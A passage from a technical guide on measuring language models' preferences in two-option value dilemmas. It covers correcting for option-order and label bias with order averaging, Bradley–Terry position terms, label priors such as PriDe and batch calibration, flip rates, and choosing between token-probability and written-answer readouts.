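In the example u is 0.462 and t is 0.762, so the mean keeps 48% of the unbiased gap. The multiplying fraction lies between zero and one for any finite bias other than zero, so the mean always keeps the direction and always shrinks the strength. The table keeps v at 1 and varies only the bias:

| Bias b | "Tell her" first | "Tell her" second | Mean probability | From mean log-odds |
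|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.731 | 0.731 | 0.731 | 0.731 |
| 0.5 | 0.818 | 0.622 | 0.720 | 0.731 |
| 2 | 0.953 | 0.269 | 0.611 | 0.731 |
| 4 | 0.993 | 0.047 | 0.520 | 0.731 |

The choice of rule hardly matters when the bias is small. In the original painting example, the probabilities 0.70 and 0.40 correspond to v = 0.22 and b = 0.63. Averaging the log-odds gives 0.555, while averaging the probabilities gives 0.55.

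Comparisons between models are more likely to go wrong, even when every model is asked the question in both orders. A model with preference v = 0.5 and no bias scores 0.622, while a model with v = 1 and bias b = 2 scores 0.611, so the model with the weaker preference appears to have the stronger one.

Real models show the effect. In *OSCAR*, Liu, Liu and colleagues (2026) studied language models acting as judges, which choose the better of two responses to a prompt. They define a judge's sensitivity as how much its log-odds rise per unit of difference in quality. When the responses are close in quality, averaging over both orders multiplies the sensitivity by about 1 − D², where D (t in the formula above) is the judge's net preference for the first slot. A judge that picks the first of two equally good responses 90% of the time has a D of 0.8 and keeps about 36% of its sensitivity.

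Liu and colleagues measured the sensitivity of 15 judges on fresh questions, with and without a position term. The loss of sensitivity followed this prediction, with a correlation of 0.99 on a logarithmic scale. Averaging over both orders left Llama-4-Scout with 54% of its adjusted sensitivity and gemma-3n-E4B with 71%. The median judge kept 93%, so the plain mean summarizes most of these models reasonably well but a few poorly. The judges rated quality rather than choosing between values, but the algebra is the same for any two options.

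### When the bias is not constant

Recovering v requires the bias to add to the value in log-odds and the first slot to give both options the same advantage. This advantage can vary between dilemmas, because each dilemma has its own pair of answers and its own b.

Suppose that the first slot adds b₁ to "tell her" but b₂ to "keep quiet". The two log-odds are v + b₁ and v − b₂, and their average is

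v + (b₁ − b₂) / 2

With v = 0.5, b₁ = 1 and b₂ = 3, the average is −0.5, so the corrected answer is to keep quiet even though the model prefers to tell the friend. The mean probability also gives the wrong direction. This error cannot be detected from the two answers alone, because any two log-odds exactly match some pair of values for v and b. It can happen, for example, when order effects depend on the quality of the options.

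Bias can also take forms other than a shift in the log-odds. A model might return the first label half the time regardless of the options, and otherwise choose "tell the friend" with its unbiased probability of 0.731. It then chooses that option with probability 0.866 when it is listed first and 0.366 when it is listed second. Averaging the log-odds gives 0.658 and averaging the probabilities gives 0.616, so both rules keep the direction of the preference but understate its strength. An analyst who knew how the bias worked could recover 0.731, up to rounding, by doubling 0.366. No single rule is correct for every kind of bias, and the earlier example returned exactly 0.731 only because it assumed that bias adds to the log-odds.

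### Estimating the order effect as a parameter

When the same options appear in many comparisons, an analyst can estimate the bias instead of averaging it away. The usual tool is the Bradley–Terry model, which dates from 1952 and gives each option i a score s(i). The difference between two scores is the log-odds of choosing one option over the other. Davidson and Beaver added an order effect in 1977, and Cai and colleagues use their version for language models:

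log-odds of i over j = s(i) − s(j) + b if i comes first
log-odds of i over j = s(i) − s(j) − b if j comes first

A program finds the scores and the value of b that make the observed choices most probable. *Accounting for Bias Enables Sustainable LLM Evaluation* (2026) recommends this type of model over average win rates. Liu and colleagues found that including a position term reduced the error in predicting unseen judgments by 14% to 23% on four datasets. On one of them, adding the term moved GPT-4 from below claude-v1 to first place, where human voters had also ranked it.

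Averaging the probabilities over both orders before fitting the model can give a different result. Take three options with scores of 2, 1 and 0 and a bias of 2. After averaging, each neighbouring pair has log-odds of 0.45, so the outer pair should have 0.90, but its averaged answers give 1.05. Cai and colleagues prove that once a set of comparisons includes three options that are all compared with one another, almost no scores can reproduce the averaged probabilities exactly, although the best approximation may be close.

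Some sets of comparisons are not enough to estimate the order effect, b. Cai and colleagues test for this by drawing each option as a point and each comparison as a line between two points. The total for a closed loop is the number of steps from the option shown first to the option shown second, minus the number of steps the other way. If the lines connect all the options and at least one loop has a nonzero total, both the scores and b can be estimated. For example, a pair shown in both orders makes a loop of two steps with a total of two.

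Any three options compared with one another also pass the test, even if each pair appears in only one order, because three terms that are each +1 or −1 cannot sum to zero. But the estimate then depends on the scores being additive. If a model really prefers telling the friend to keeping quiet, keeping quiet to dropping a hint, and dropping a hint to telling her, the fit may count this cycle as an order effect. Showing each pair in both orders avoids this problem.

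The test fails when the candid option always comes first and the caring option second. Every step from a candid option to a caring one then adds one and every step back subtracts one, so all loops total zero, whether the model favours candour or the first slot. The value benchmark GYROval comes close to this design. Didenko and colleagues kept the order fixed, and where they could identify which option counted towards a model's score, it came second in 129 of 141 items. On those 129 items, a model with no preferences and a bias of 1 towards the second slot would choose the counted option 73% of the time, and one with the opposite bias would choose it 27% of the time.

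A small pilot found no substantial order effect, but Didenko and colleagues no longer have its details and plan to repeat part of the study in both orders. They propose three checks that need no answer key: whether each position receives half of the choices when both orders are pooled, how often swapping the options changes the model's choice, and how often the model chooses the same position in both orders.

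GYROval also differs from a tournament in that most dilemmas have their own two options, which are never compared with another dilemma's options. Using a single order then gives one number per dilemma and no information about the bias b. Showing a few dilemmas in both orders would be enough to estimate b and subtract it from the rest, with slightly more queries than a single order needs, but only if b is the same across dilemmas.

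Xu, Zeng and colleagues (2026), in *When Can You Debias an LLM Judge?*, fitted position terms for 15 judges that compared answers to factual questions. The term was +1.36 for Claude Opus 4.8, +0.95 for GPT-5.1, +0.01 for DeepSeek-V4-pro and −2.40 for DeepSeek-chat. Under Liu and colleagues' formula, a plain mean would leave weak preferences at about 65% of their strength for Claude Opus 4.8, 80% for GPT-5.1, 100% for DeepSeek-V4-pro and 30% for DeepSeek-chat. The estimate for Claude Opus 4.8 is rough because it comes from a single set of 30 answers.

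The same study explains why order is easier to correct than other surface features. An analyst can move an option from first to second place, but the longer option stays longer in every order. If a model tends to choose long options, no number of comparisons can separate that tendency from a preference for what the option proposes. Xu, Zeng and colleagues increased the number of comparisons 26-fold and learned nothing more about how much of the preference came from length and how much from content. Taking a majority vote over both orders didn't improve their rankings either. They succeeded by writing a short and a long version of each answer and comparing those, which for a value question means writing each option at two lengths. In GYROval, the second option is on average about six characters longer than the first and contains more hedging, and swapping the two would leave both differences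 in place.

Modeling the bias also cannot recover a preference that never affects the choice. DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-70B picked the first response in more than 99% of the swapped comparisons that Liu and colleagues examined. Its estimated sensitivity was zero even after they accounted for position.

### Balancing more than the order

A rating scale is also a list of options. In *Am I More Pointwise or Pairwise?*, Xu, Hirasawa and colleagues (2026) asked six open-weight models to rate texts from 1 to 5, with a description of each score. They listed the scores in ten orders (five rotations of the scale and five of its reverse), so that every score appeared twice at every position. Without a position bias, each position would receive 20% of the choices. On a set of news summaries, Gemma-3-27B chose the last position 31% of the time and the first 12%, while GPT-OSS-20B favoured the first.

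Exact balance mattered less than variety. Answers averaged over ten random orders agreed with human ratings about as well as those averaged over the ten balanced ones. Among the models that benefited, three orders gave about two-thirds of the improvement and five gave about 85%. Averaging over orders improved on repeating the usual order mainly for the models with the strongest bias.

When a prompt asks for several ratings at once, the order of the criteria also changes the scores. Balancing six criteria in the same way takes 12 orders, and combining each of these with ten orders of the scale would take 120 calls per text. Randomly sampling from the 120 combinations would take fewer calls, though the study tested random orders of the criteria and of the scale separately.

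Brucks and Toubia (2025), in *Prompt architecture induces methodological artifacts in large language models*, tested every combination of five prompt features with two options each, which made 32 versions. They showed GPT-4 three sets of items, such as countries, and asked which of the last two sets was closer to the first or, in half the versions, which was farther from it. They also varied whether the labels were letters or symbols, the order of the last two sets, the order of those sets' labels, and whether the prompt requested an explanation or told the model not to give one. Using all 32 versions with 180 triplets of sets produced 5,760 answers.

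Because Brucks and Toubia filled the sets at random, an unbiased model should choose neither of the last two more than half the time. GPT-4 was most biased in the version that put the labels in the order A, B, C and used the word "closer". There it chose B, which was also the first of the two options, 91.67% of the time. Llama 3.1 reached 99.44% in a version with symbols.

The features also changed one another's effects. GPT-4 chose the first option in 54% of cases when the labels were letters and 73% when they were symbols, so removing familiar labels increased its position bias. Asking for an explanation reduced GPT-4's bias towards the first option but increased GPT-3's. A researcher therefore cannot find the least biased setting for each feature separately and then combine them.

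The bias disappeared when Brucks and Toubia took the majority answer over all 32 versions. The second set then won 50.01% of the time for GPT-4 and 50.06% for Llama 3.1. These figures are weaker evidence than they look because the versions treat the two randomly filled sets alike. Any model would come out near 50%, even one that answered at random, as Brucks and Toubia note. They therefore ran a separate check on single words, using a rough computer measure of similarity in meaning, and found that pooling the versions also made the answers more accurate. For researchers who can't run the full design, they recommend balancing at least the order and the labels.

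For a value question with two options, averaging over both orders already removes much of the bias from position and letter, because b is their joint effect when A always labels the first option. Crossing letters with positions takes four prompts and is needed only to tell the two biases apart. The value of b can depend on other features, such as whether the labels are letters or symbols, but it still cancels as long as both orders appear under each setting.

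Each added feature with two settings doubles the number of versions of a question. *Token Noise and the Illusion of Preference* (Mohammadi, 2026) combined ten small edits to a question about two flights to make 1,024 versions, then added the word "only" before the cheaper price in each. For one model, Muse Glimmer, the extra word made the cheaper flight more likely in 347 versions, less likely in 429 and no different in 248. Repeating a single version would not have shown that the effect varied between versions.

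## Estimating and removing a preference for answer labels

Averaging over option orders takes several model calls per question. Another correction takes fewer calls. It estimates once how much the model prefers each answer label, then removes that preference from the model's answers to questions asked in a single order. The estimate, called a label prior, gives each label i a probability π(i), and these probabilities add up to one.

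If the model gives label i the probability p(i), the analyst divides p(i) by the label's prior, π(i), for every label and rescales the results to sum to one. Suppose a model choosing between A and B answers A with a probability of 0.70, and its prior for A is 0.60. The ratios are 0.70 / 0.60 = 1.17 for A and 0.30 / 0.40 = 0.75 for B, which gives A a corrected probability of 0.61. With two options, this is the same as subtracting the log-odds of the prior from the log-odds of the answer.

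Estimating the prior is the hard part because it should measure the model's preference among the labels when the options give it no reason to choose, and every real question gives it reasons.

### Empty inputs, random words and batches

Contextual calibration, an early solution, estimates a model's preference for each label by giving it inputs with no content. In *Calibrate Before Use*, Zhao, Wallace and colleagues (2021) showed GPT-3 two short film reviews, labelled Negative and Positive, then put "N/A" in place of a third. A model with no preference would have given each label a probability of 50%, but GPT-3 gave Positive 61.8%. The researchers averaged the probabilities from three such inputs ("N/A", an empty string and a placeholder for a missing word) and used the result as the model's prior for each label. The method raised average accuracy by up to 30 percentage points.

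Some of the bias came from the label words. In a task with 14 equally common topics, GPT-3 predicted "book" 11 times as often as "artist", and it generally predicted labels more often if they were more frequent on the web.

Fei, Hou and colleagues (2023) found in *Mitigating Label Biases for In-context Learning* that "N/A" is not neutral either, since calibrating with it tilted the model GPT-J towards "positive" in sentiment tasks. Their alternative, domain-context calibration, draws random words from the texts that the model has to classify. It combines them into 20 strings, each about as long as a typical text, and averages the model's answers to them.

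The measured preference depended heavily on where the random words came from. In a task about hate speech on Twitter, GPT-J had no preference between "hate" and "neutral" after random English words, but gave "hate" a probability of 0.95 after random words from the tweets. The two classes were nearly equal in size, so it was reasonable to treat this preference as an error. Across the tasks tested, the correction raised the average score by 20% for GPT-J and 18% for GPT-3.

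The same step is harder to justify for a value question. Random words from a set of dilemmas might include "lie", "hurt" and "savings". If the labels are meaningful words such as "acceptable" and "wrong", the model's response to these random words may be part of what the survey is meant to measure. Arbitrary labels such as A and B avoid this problem, but a model's preference for one letter over the other may differ between scrambled text and a readable dilemma.

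*Batch Calibration* (Zhou, Wan and colleagues, 2023) avoids artificial inputs because they fail when a task compares two texts. One task asks whether a sentence contains the answer to a question. When "N/A" replaces both the sentence and the question, the model tends to say yes, apparently because the two texts match. On that task, contextual calibration cut the accuracy of a small PaLM 2 model from 81% to 57%.

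Zhou and colleagues average each label's probability over a batch of real inputs, then subtract that average from the label's score. The method needs no extra model calls, and about ten inputs were enough for good results. Average accuracy over 13 tasks rose from 66% to 74% for the small model and from 75% to 81% for a larger one. Later versions divide by the average instead of subtracting it. Both versions treat the labels as tied when an input's probabilities exactly match the averages.

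Later tests were less favourable to these methods. In *Beyond Performance*, Reif and Schwartz (2024) tested the two older methods on 279 tasks with ten models. Contextual calibration improved accuracy little or not at all, and it made label bias substantially worse in models trained to follow instructions. Domain-context calibration often helped, but it mostly failed with instruction-trained models when the prompt contained eight or more worked examples. Nearly all chat models today have had such training, so the early gains with GPT-3 are a poor guide to how well calibrating with an empty input would work now.

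Batch priors have also had mixed results. *AnyJev Technical Report*, by Zhang, Yang and colleagues (2026), describes a tool that reads a model's choice from its token probabilities. On three small tasks, adding a batch prior to an average over rotations raised mean accuracy by 0.7 to 2.9 points. On a larger test of 46,320 decisions, it lowered accuracy from 68.0% to 65.0% for one Qwen model and from 67.6% to 65.6% for another. Zhang, Yang and colleagues warn that the correction does harm when the inputs' true answers are concentrated on a few labels, but they do not show that this caused the drop.

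They also needed an answer key to set the correction's strength. Their formula divides by the prior raised to the power 0.75, an exponent they chose by scoring 230 combinations of model and question against correct answers. They also used the key to detect the drop in accuracy, so they could recommend leaving the prior out for that test. Questions about values have no answer key, so a researcher who asks them can't choose the exponent or detect a drop in accuracy this way.

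### A questionnaire with "agree" always first

The average over a batch of questions measures label preference only if the model's answers would be spread evenly over the labels without that preference. Exam writers can arrange this by placing the correct answers at random. Attitude questionnaires usually don't meet this condition, because they list "agree" before "disagree" for every statement.

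Suppose a model has no label preference at all and agrees with four statements, each to a different degree. "Agree" is always option A. The average probability of A is 0.80, so a batch prior treats 0.80 as the model's fondness for the letter A:

| Probability of "agree" | After dividing by the batch prior |
|---|---|
| 0.95 | 0.83 |
| 0.85 | 0.59 |
| 0.80 | 0.50 |
| 0.60 | 0.27 |

The model agreed with every statement, but after correction it appears undecided about one and opposed to another. Raising the prior to the power 0.75 does not solve this problem, because the 0.80 becomes 0.59 but the 0.60 becomes 0.35, which still counts as disagreement.

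In log-odds, the answer to statement i is v(i) + b, where v(i) is the model's opinion and b is its preference for A. If "agree" is always A, only the sum can be estimated from the answers. Dividing the label probabilities by a batch prior subtracts the same amount from every statement's log-odds, which preserves the order of the statements and the gaps between them but removes the overall level. If one model accepts most of the statements and another rejects most of them, the corrected probabilities of agreeing would be centred near one half for both. The correction would therefore erase the difference in their overall agreement, which may be what the survey was meant to measure.

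A researcher can't assume that a model's lean towards an answer reflects an opinion. *Questioning the Survey Responses of Large Language Models*, a 2023 study of how models fill in a US census survey, found a substantial bias towards the label A in every model. Training on instructions or human feedback did not noticeably weaken it. When the researchers averaged over all possible orders of the options, the models without such training split their answers almost evenly, so their apparent preferences had come mostly from the labels and the order.

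Reif and Schwartz separate a model's preference for a label from how often that label is correct. They average the model's probabilities separately for questions whose correct answer is "yes" and those whose correct answer is "no", then average the two results. A perfect model then scores 0.5 for each label, even if "yes" is correct 80% of the time. This method can't be applied to value questions, because they have no correct answers to group them by.

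Estimating the prior only under balanced orders fixes this problem for value questions. If the same four statements also appear with "disagree" as option A, the probabilities of A in the second round are 0.05, 0.15, 0.20 and 0.40. The average probability of A over all eight answers is then 0.50, so the correction rightly leaves the answers unchanged.

Asking each statement once, with "agree" first for a random half of them, takes half as many queries as asking each in both orders, but with few statements the random split can distort the estimate. If the statements at 0.95 and 0.85 have "agree" first and the other two have "disagree" first, A averages 0.60 and the model seems to prefer A. Asking every statement in both orders removes this source of error.

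Balancing the order of the options cannot remove a tendency to agree with any statement. *Acquiescence Bias in Large Language Models* (2025) quotes a standard definition of acquiescence as "the tendency to endorse any assertion made in a question, regardless of its content", and cites an estimate of about 10% for its size in people. A model with this tendency picks "agree" whether that option is labeled A or B, so the tendency is still mistaken for opinion after the correction. Detecting it requires also asking about the opposite statement, which changes the wording as well as the order.

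Order effects and acquiescence, the tendency to agree, can differ greatly in size within one model. *Do LLMs exhibit human-like response biases?* (2023) measured both on survey questions. On the study's scale, the 7-billion-parameter version of Llama 2 had an order effect of 24.9 and an acquiescence of 1.9. The 13-billion version had an order effect of 45.8 and an acquiescence of −11.9, so it leaned away from agreeing. These models are old, but the results show why a prior for the letter A should not be used as a measure of agreeableness.

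### Deriving the prior from rotations

PriDe, the method that Zheng and colleagues proposed for exam questions, builds balanced orders into the estimate. It starts from a factorisation. Suppose a question has K options and the analyst asks it in all K rotations. In rotation r, label i stands for option o(r, i). The probability of label i is then assumed to be

p_r(i) = π(i) · u(o(r, i)) / Z_r

Here π(i) is the label prior, u(j) is the probability the model would assign to option j if it had no label preference, and Z_r is the constant that makes the probabilities in rotation r add up to one. The formula assumes that the model's preference for an option does not depend on the order of the options, and that its preference for a label does not depend on which option it is attached to.

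Taking logarithms turns the product into a sum:

log p_r(i) = log π(i) + log u(o(r, i)) − log Z_r

We now average over the K rotations while keeping the label fixed. Label i carries every option exactly once, so the average of the middle term runs over all the options:

(1/K) Σ_r log p_r(i) = log π(i) + (1/K) Σ_j log u(j) − (1/K) Σ_r log Z_r

The last two terms don't depend on the label i, so they cancel when the analyst takes exponentials and rescales the results to add up to one, which leaves π(i). The estimate doesn't require correct answers, and it works for any set of orders in which each option appears under each label equally often.

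Averaging over orders combines the results for each option across all the labels, which cancels the effect of the labels. This derivation uses the same model calls but combines the results for each label across all the options, so the effect of the options cancels instead.

In one version of the earlier example about the friend who paints, the model has a preference of 1 for telling her and a bias of 2 towards the first option. The log-odds of A over B are 3 when A means "tell her" and 1 when A means "keep quiet". Their average is 2, so the prior is 0.881 for A and 0.119 for B.

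When "tell her" is option A, the model gives it a probability of 0.953. Dividing by the prior gives 0.953 / 0.881 = 1.08 for A and 0.047 / 0.119 = 0.40 for B, and rescaling makes the probability of telling her 0.731. In log-odds, the same calculation is 3 − 2 = 1. In the other order, A means keeping quiet and its corrected log-odds are 1 − 2 = −1, so the probability of telling her is again 0.731, which is the unbiased value.

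Averaging the logarithms matters here too. The plain mean of the two probabilities of A, 0.953 and 0.731, is 0.842, which has log-odds of only 1.67. Dividing by that prior leaves "tell her" at 0.79 in one order and 0.66 in the other. So when the preferences are strong, a batch average is slightly wrong even if the orders are balanced.

### Reusing the prior on other questions

So far, PriDe has saved nothing, since the analyst has already asked the question in every rotation. The saving comes from using the prior on other questions:

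1. Choose about 5% of the questions at random and ask each in all its rotations.
2. Compute a prior for each of these questions and average the priors.
3. Ask every remaining question once, in its usual order, and divide the answer probabilities by the average prior.

For 1,000 questions, this takes 1,150 calls instead of 4,000 with four options, and 1,050 instead of 2,000 with two. For a short survey, the reduction in calls hardly justifies the additional assumption. Five per cent of the 18 dilemmas that Won and colleagues used is less than one dilemma, and asking all 18 once in each order takes only 36 calls.

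Zheng and colleagues tested the method on their 20 models. The estimated prior was stable whether they used 2% or 20% of the questions, and it matched the letters each model favoured. For the same small number of calls, the method reduced label imbalance more than rotating the options on part of the test. The method needs answer probabilities, which weren't available for GPT-3.5, so they approximated them by sampling 100 replies to each prompt.

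Dividing by the prior mostly changed answers to which the model had given a low probability, and the new answer was typically one of the model's top two options. Averaging over rotations also changed confident answers, and it more often switched to the option the model had ranked last. In a value survey, a borrowed prior therefore mainly affects answers to close dilemmas, where an error in the prior does the most harm.

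The third step requires a further assumption, that the label preference is about the same for every question. Suppose the painting question has a bias of 2, but other questions in the survey gave an average prior with log-odds of 1. The correction then removes only half of the bias:

| Log-odds of the prior | "Tell her" as A | "Tell her" as B |
|---|---|---|
| 0 (no correction) | 0.953 | 0.269 |
| 1 | 0.881 | 0.500 |
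| 2 (correct) | 0.731 | 0.731 |
| 3 | 0.500 | 0.881 |

An analyst who asks the question only with "tell her" as A and subtracts the borrowed prior of 1 reports 0.881, which overstates the preference. Subtracting a prior of 3 would make the model look undecided. A borrowed prior can also reverse a correct answer. A model with a preference of 0.5 for telling her and no label bias on this question gives "tell her" a probability of 0.62, but subtracting a prior of 1 lowers this to 0.38.

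Biases that point in opposite directions can also cancel out in an average. If the model is biased towards A on half of the questions and equally biased towards B on the other half, the average prior is even, and dividing by it leaves both biases in place.

Zheng and colleagues tested how well priors transfer between five groups of exam questions. A prior from one group still reduced the imbalance in the others, but accuracy fell slightly when the subjects were very different. They recommend estimating the prior again when the subject changes. Moving from honesty between friends to animal welfare or public spending in a value survey may well be such a change, and the survey has no accuracy score to show whether the old prior made the results worse.

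Zhang and colleagues found direct evidence that the factorisation is only approximate. If it were exact, averaging log-probabilities over all rotations would make a model's answer independent of option order. They tested this on two tasks with 20 options each. Reversing the list changed about 33% of the answers before averaging, and still changed 14% on one task and 18% on the other after averaging over all 20 rotations. The problem is probably smaller for short lists, where each option has fewer neighbours.

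An analyst can test a borrowed prior without an answer key by keeping some questions out of the estimate, asking them in both orders and using the prior to correct each answer. The two corrected answers to each question should agree up to sampling noise. The prior is too weak for these questions if "tell her" still gets a consistently higher probability as option A than as option B, and too strong if the probability is consistently lower.

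### Flip rate and positional skew

Removing even an accurately estimated label prior may leave many answers dependent on option order. Ok and colleagues' study of 41 open-weight models shows why by splitting label bias into two parts. They first measure how often a model chooses each label across all questions and balanced orders. The standard deviation of those shares is the pooled bias, which is zero when the model uses every label equally often.

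The pooled bias is exactly the flip rate multiplied by what they call the positional skew:

pooled bias = flip rate × positional skew

The skew is the same standard deviation, calculated only from questions whose chosen option changes with the order. The formula holds because a question on which the model always picks the same option adds equally to every label's share, since that option appears under each label equally often. Only questions whose chosen option changes can make the overall shares uneven, and they do so in proportion to how many there are.

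Here are two invented models that answer 100 two-option dilemmas in both orders. When a dilemma flips, the model has chosen the same letter both times:

| | Model X | Model Y |
|---|---|---|
| Dilemmas that flip | 60 | 20 |
| Flips that stay on A | 40 | 20 |
| Flips that stay on B | 20 | 0 |
| Positional skew | 0.167 | 0.500 |
| Pooled bias | 0.100 | 0.100 |
| Share of answers that are A | 60% | 60% |

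Both models choose A 60% of the time, but X changes sides on three times as many dilemmas. Reporting only how often each model chose each letter would make them look equally biased.

The formula requires balanced orders. In the questionnaire with "agree" always first, a model that firmly agrees with everything always answers A, even though its flip rate is zero. Ok and colleagues give a version for unbalanced orders that subtracts the uneven label shares caused by stable answers. It still requires at least two orders to identify which answers are stable.

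They then measured how each correction changes the two parts, using exam questions with at least three options. The "accuracy range" below is the difference in accuracy between placing every correct answer at the model's best letter and placing it at the worst. The changes in skew are percentages calculated from average changes in its logarithm:

| Correction | Change in skew | Questions that stopped flipping | Questions that started flipping | Accuracy range |
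|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | – | – | 16.7 points |
| PriDe | −32% | 3.5% | 2.7% | 9.6 points |
| Batch prior | −39% | 2.6% | 1.3% | 8.2 points |
| Each order combined with its reversal | −24% | 15.9% | 0.9% | 8.2 points |
| PriDe, then reversal | −37% | 16.7% | 1.0% | 5.3 points |
| Batch prior, then reversal | −46% | 16.9% | 0.9% | 4.6 points |

Correcting with a label prior does about as well on the accuracy range as combining each option order with its reversal, which multiplies each option's probabilities from the two orders. But the priors mainly reduce the skew. They lower the flip rate by only about one percentage point, because few questions stop flipping and some others start. Combining the two orders removes about a third of the flips.

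Without a correction, 15.4% of pairs of models swapped places in the accuracy ranking when the option order changed. PriDe left that figure unchanged, while combining each order with its reversal lowered it to 10.6%. An auditor who ranks companies' models on a value survey should therefore not expect correcting for a label prior to make the ranking much less dependent on option order.

Combining an option order with its reversal leaves some letter preferences in place that label priors can remove. Ok and colleagues added artificial letter preferences to the models' scores on MMLU. Reversal fully cancelled a preference for early letters over late ones, but left a preference for A and D over B and C almost intact. PriDe largely removed every pattern of preference they tried. About half of the spread in the models' own preferences on four-option questions was of the kind that reversal doesn't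 remove, which helps explain why using both corrections works best.

Some current models seem to have almost no label preference. On MMLU, GPT-6-luna gave more than one answer across the four rotations on 34% of questions, but its skew was 0.011, so the share of each letter differed from 25% by less than one percentage point. Correcting with a label prior would barely change this model's answers. Many of its changes between rotations are run-to-run noise, which is better addressed by taking more samples.

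When Ok and colleagues combined each option order with its reversal, about two in five of the questions whose answers stopped flipping settled on a wrong option. In nine out of ten of those cases, the model had already been choosing that option more often than any other.

With only two options, averaging over both orders automatically reduces the flip rate to zero, because both orders produce the same average. Zhang and colleagues observed this on a yes-or-no task about detecting malicious instructions, where the flip rate fell from 18% to zero for the eight models they could use. Accuracy changed for seven of these models but rose for only three.

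Value questions have no answer key to show whether a steadier answer is also a better one. Researchers can still measure the flip rate and skew of the original answers, and should report them next to the corrected result.

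## Reading answer probabilities or the written answer

Averaging over option orders and dividing by a label prior both require a number for each option, such as the model's 0.70 for "tell her". A researcher can get this number from the model's token probabilities or from its written replies, and the model's preferred option sometimes differs between the two.

### Four readouts

The quickest method uses only the model's probabilities for the first token of its reply. The researcher takes the probabilities of the answer labels and rescales them to add up to one. Researchers can easily look up the wrong token, because many models treat "A" and "A" with a space in front as different tokens. Shen, Singh and colleagues (2025), in *Revisiting LLM Value Probing Strategies*, found that using one instead of the other could change more than half of the answers.

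Another readout scores the whole text of each option, for example "A. Tell her what you think." The researcher supplies this text as the model's reply and reads the probability of each of its n tokens. Shen and colleagues then take the geometric mean of these probabilities, which is the inverse of a measure called perplexity, and rescale the options' scores to add up to one:

s = (p₁ · p₂ · … · pₙ)^(1/n)

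The n-th root keeps long options from losing just because they have more tokens, but it can also distort the model's preference. Once a model has produced a label, it can usually copy the rest of the option with near certainty. If two options have five tokens each and label probabilities of 0.9 and 0.1, their scores are 0.98 and 0.63, which rescale to 0.61 and 0.39, so a strong preference looks weak. Differences in length can even reverse the preference. An option with a label probability of 0.4 followed by nine near-certain tokens scores 0.91, while one with a label probability of 0.6 followed by two such tokens scores only 0.84.

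The other two readouts need only the model's replies. In one, the researcher asks for a letter many times and uses each option's share of the replies. In the other, the model answers in its own words, and a person or a program sorts each reply into an option. Sorting can be difficult. In *My Answer is C* (Wang, Ma and colleagues, 2024), searching replies for matching text classified only 55% correctly. A small language model reached 72% with four examples in its prompt, and 99% after training on 1,000 hand-labelled replies.

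| Readout | Access needed | Calls per question form |
|---|---|---|
| First token | Probabilities of the next token | One |
| Full option text | Probabilities of text that the researcher supplies | One per option |
| Share of repeated samples | Replies | One per sample |
| Classified free reply | Replies and a classifier | One per sample, plus the sorting |

Anyone who runs an open-weight model can use all four, but only the last two are available for GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.1 Sol. According to OpenAI's *Using GPT-6*, as it stood in late November 2026, developers can request token probabilities only with reasoning switched off, which these two models do not allow. GPT-6.1 Terra, GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna do let developers switch it off.

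Researchers commonly make a model start with a label by writing the opening of its reply ("My answer is") and letting the model continue, but some models no longer allow this either. Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2 migration guide* lists such prefilled replies among the requests that return an error. Both models also reason before they answer, and developers can't turn this off.

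### Sampling error and the strength of a preference

Where token probabilities are available, a single call shows both the direction and the strength of a preference, without sampling noise. Counting replies is much less efficient. If a model picks "tell her" with probability p on one question form, its share of N independent replies has a standard error of

√(p(1 − p) / N)

At p = 0.5, the standard error is 0.16 for 10 replies, 0.05 for 100 and 0.025 for 400. A 95% confidence interval extends about two standard errors to each side, so 100 replies are too few to distinguish a probability of 0.55 from 0.5, which takes about 380.

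The noise matters less for an average over a long survey. Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, splits the variance of such an average into a part from the choice of questions and a part from the random draw of each answer. In one of his examples, the answer probabilities are spread evenly between zero and one. Asking each question twice then cuts the total variance by a third, and asking six times cuts it by five-ninths. Reading the probabilities removes the second part, which cuts the total by two-thirds. The remaining third comes from the choice of questions, so an auditor who cares only about the dilemmas in the survey can ignore it.

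Sampling the same prompt more times does not correct for the effect of option order. Didenko and colleagues cite a comparison in which researchers used the same budget either for more samples or for different orders. Varying the order raised agreement with human judges from 60.9% to 62.5% for GPT-4 and from 55.6% to 58.7% for ChatGPT.

Token probabilities from a commercial service can also vary a little when the same request is repeated. *Implicit and Explicit Research Quality Score Probabilities from ChatGPT* (2025) repeated a request to grade a piece of research from one to four stars. The model gave three stars a probability of 90% in one run and 82% in another. The largest changes seemed to come when the format of the reply also changed, but the probabilities sometimes differed even when the reply was identical.

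Studies of models as judges suggest that answer probabilities contain information that the top answer leaves out. In *Improving LLM-as-a-Judge Inference with the Judgment Distribution*, Wang, Zhang and Choi (2025) had GPT-4o and three smaller models assess responses to prompts, mostly by scoring them from 1 to 9. They compared the most probable score with the probability-weighted mean of all the scores. The mean matched human preferences more often in 92 of 120 cases.

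When GPT-4o scored responses one at a time, two responses had the same most probable score in 17% of comparisons. In those ties, the mean score still favoured the better response 72% of the time. For a value question with two options, the equivalent choice is between reporting the answer "tell her" and reporting its probability, 0.55. The judges' results are a good reason to report the probability, though no human label can confirm that it is the right strength for a value.

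### When the first token and the written reply disagree

The first-token readout works only if the model usually starts its reply with a label. Suppose a model starts with "Sure" 97% of the time, with A 2% of the time and with B 1% of the time. Rescaling the label probabilities to sum to 1 gives A a probability of 0.67. But if the model chooses B in nine out of ten replies that start with "Sure", and A in the rest, A's share of all written replies is only 0.02 + 0.97 × 0.1 ≈ 0.12. The readout reflects only the 3% of replies that start with a label. Researchers can detect this problem by checking the labels' total probability before rescaling.

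In February 2024, Wang, Ma and colleagues measured how often the most probable label at the first token differs from the choice in the written reply when models answer opinion questions. They gave six open-weight chat models from the Llama 2 and Mistral families 414 questions from Pew Research Center surveys, each in ten random option orders and under four versions of the instructions. The mismatch was as high as 66.2% for the smallest Llama 2 model and fell to 13.3% for the largest. Refusals explained many mismatches, since the smallest model declined to answer up to 51.4% of the time, but a considerable share had other causes.

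Stricter instructions to start with a letter reduced the mismatch for most models. Adding a sample question and answer worked less well. The sample ended with "Answer: C", and the first-token readout for the largest Llama 2 model was then C about 85% of the time, compared with 32% under the strictest instruction. The written replies were spread more evenly over the options.

For five of the six models, the written replies also varied less than the first-token answers across the ten option orders. For the smallest Llama 2 model under the loosest instructions, the entropy of the answers was 1.19 for the first token and 0.41 for the written reply. Some of this consistency may come from refusals, because a model that refuses under every order counts as consistent.

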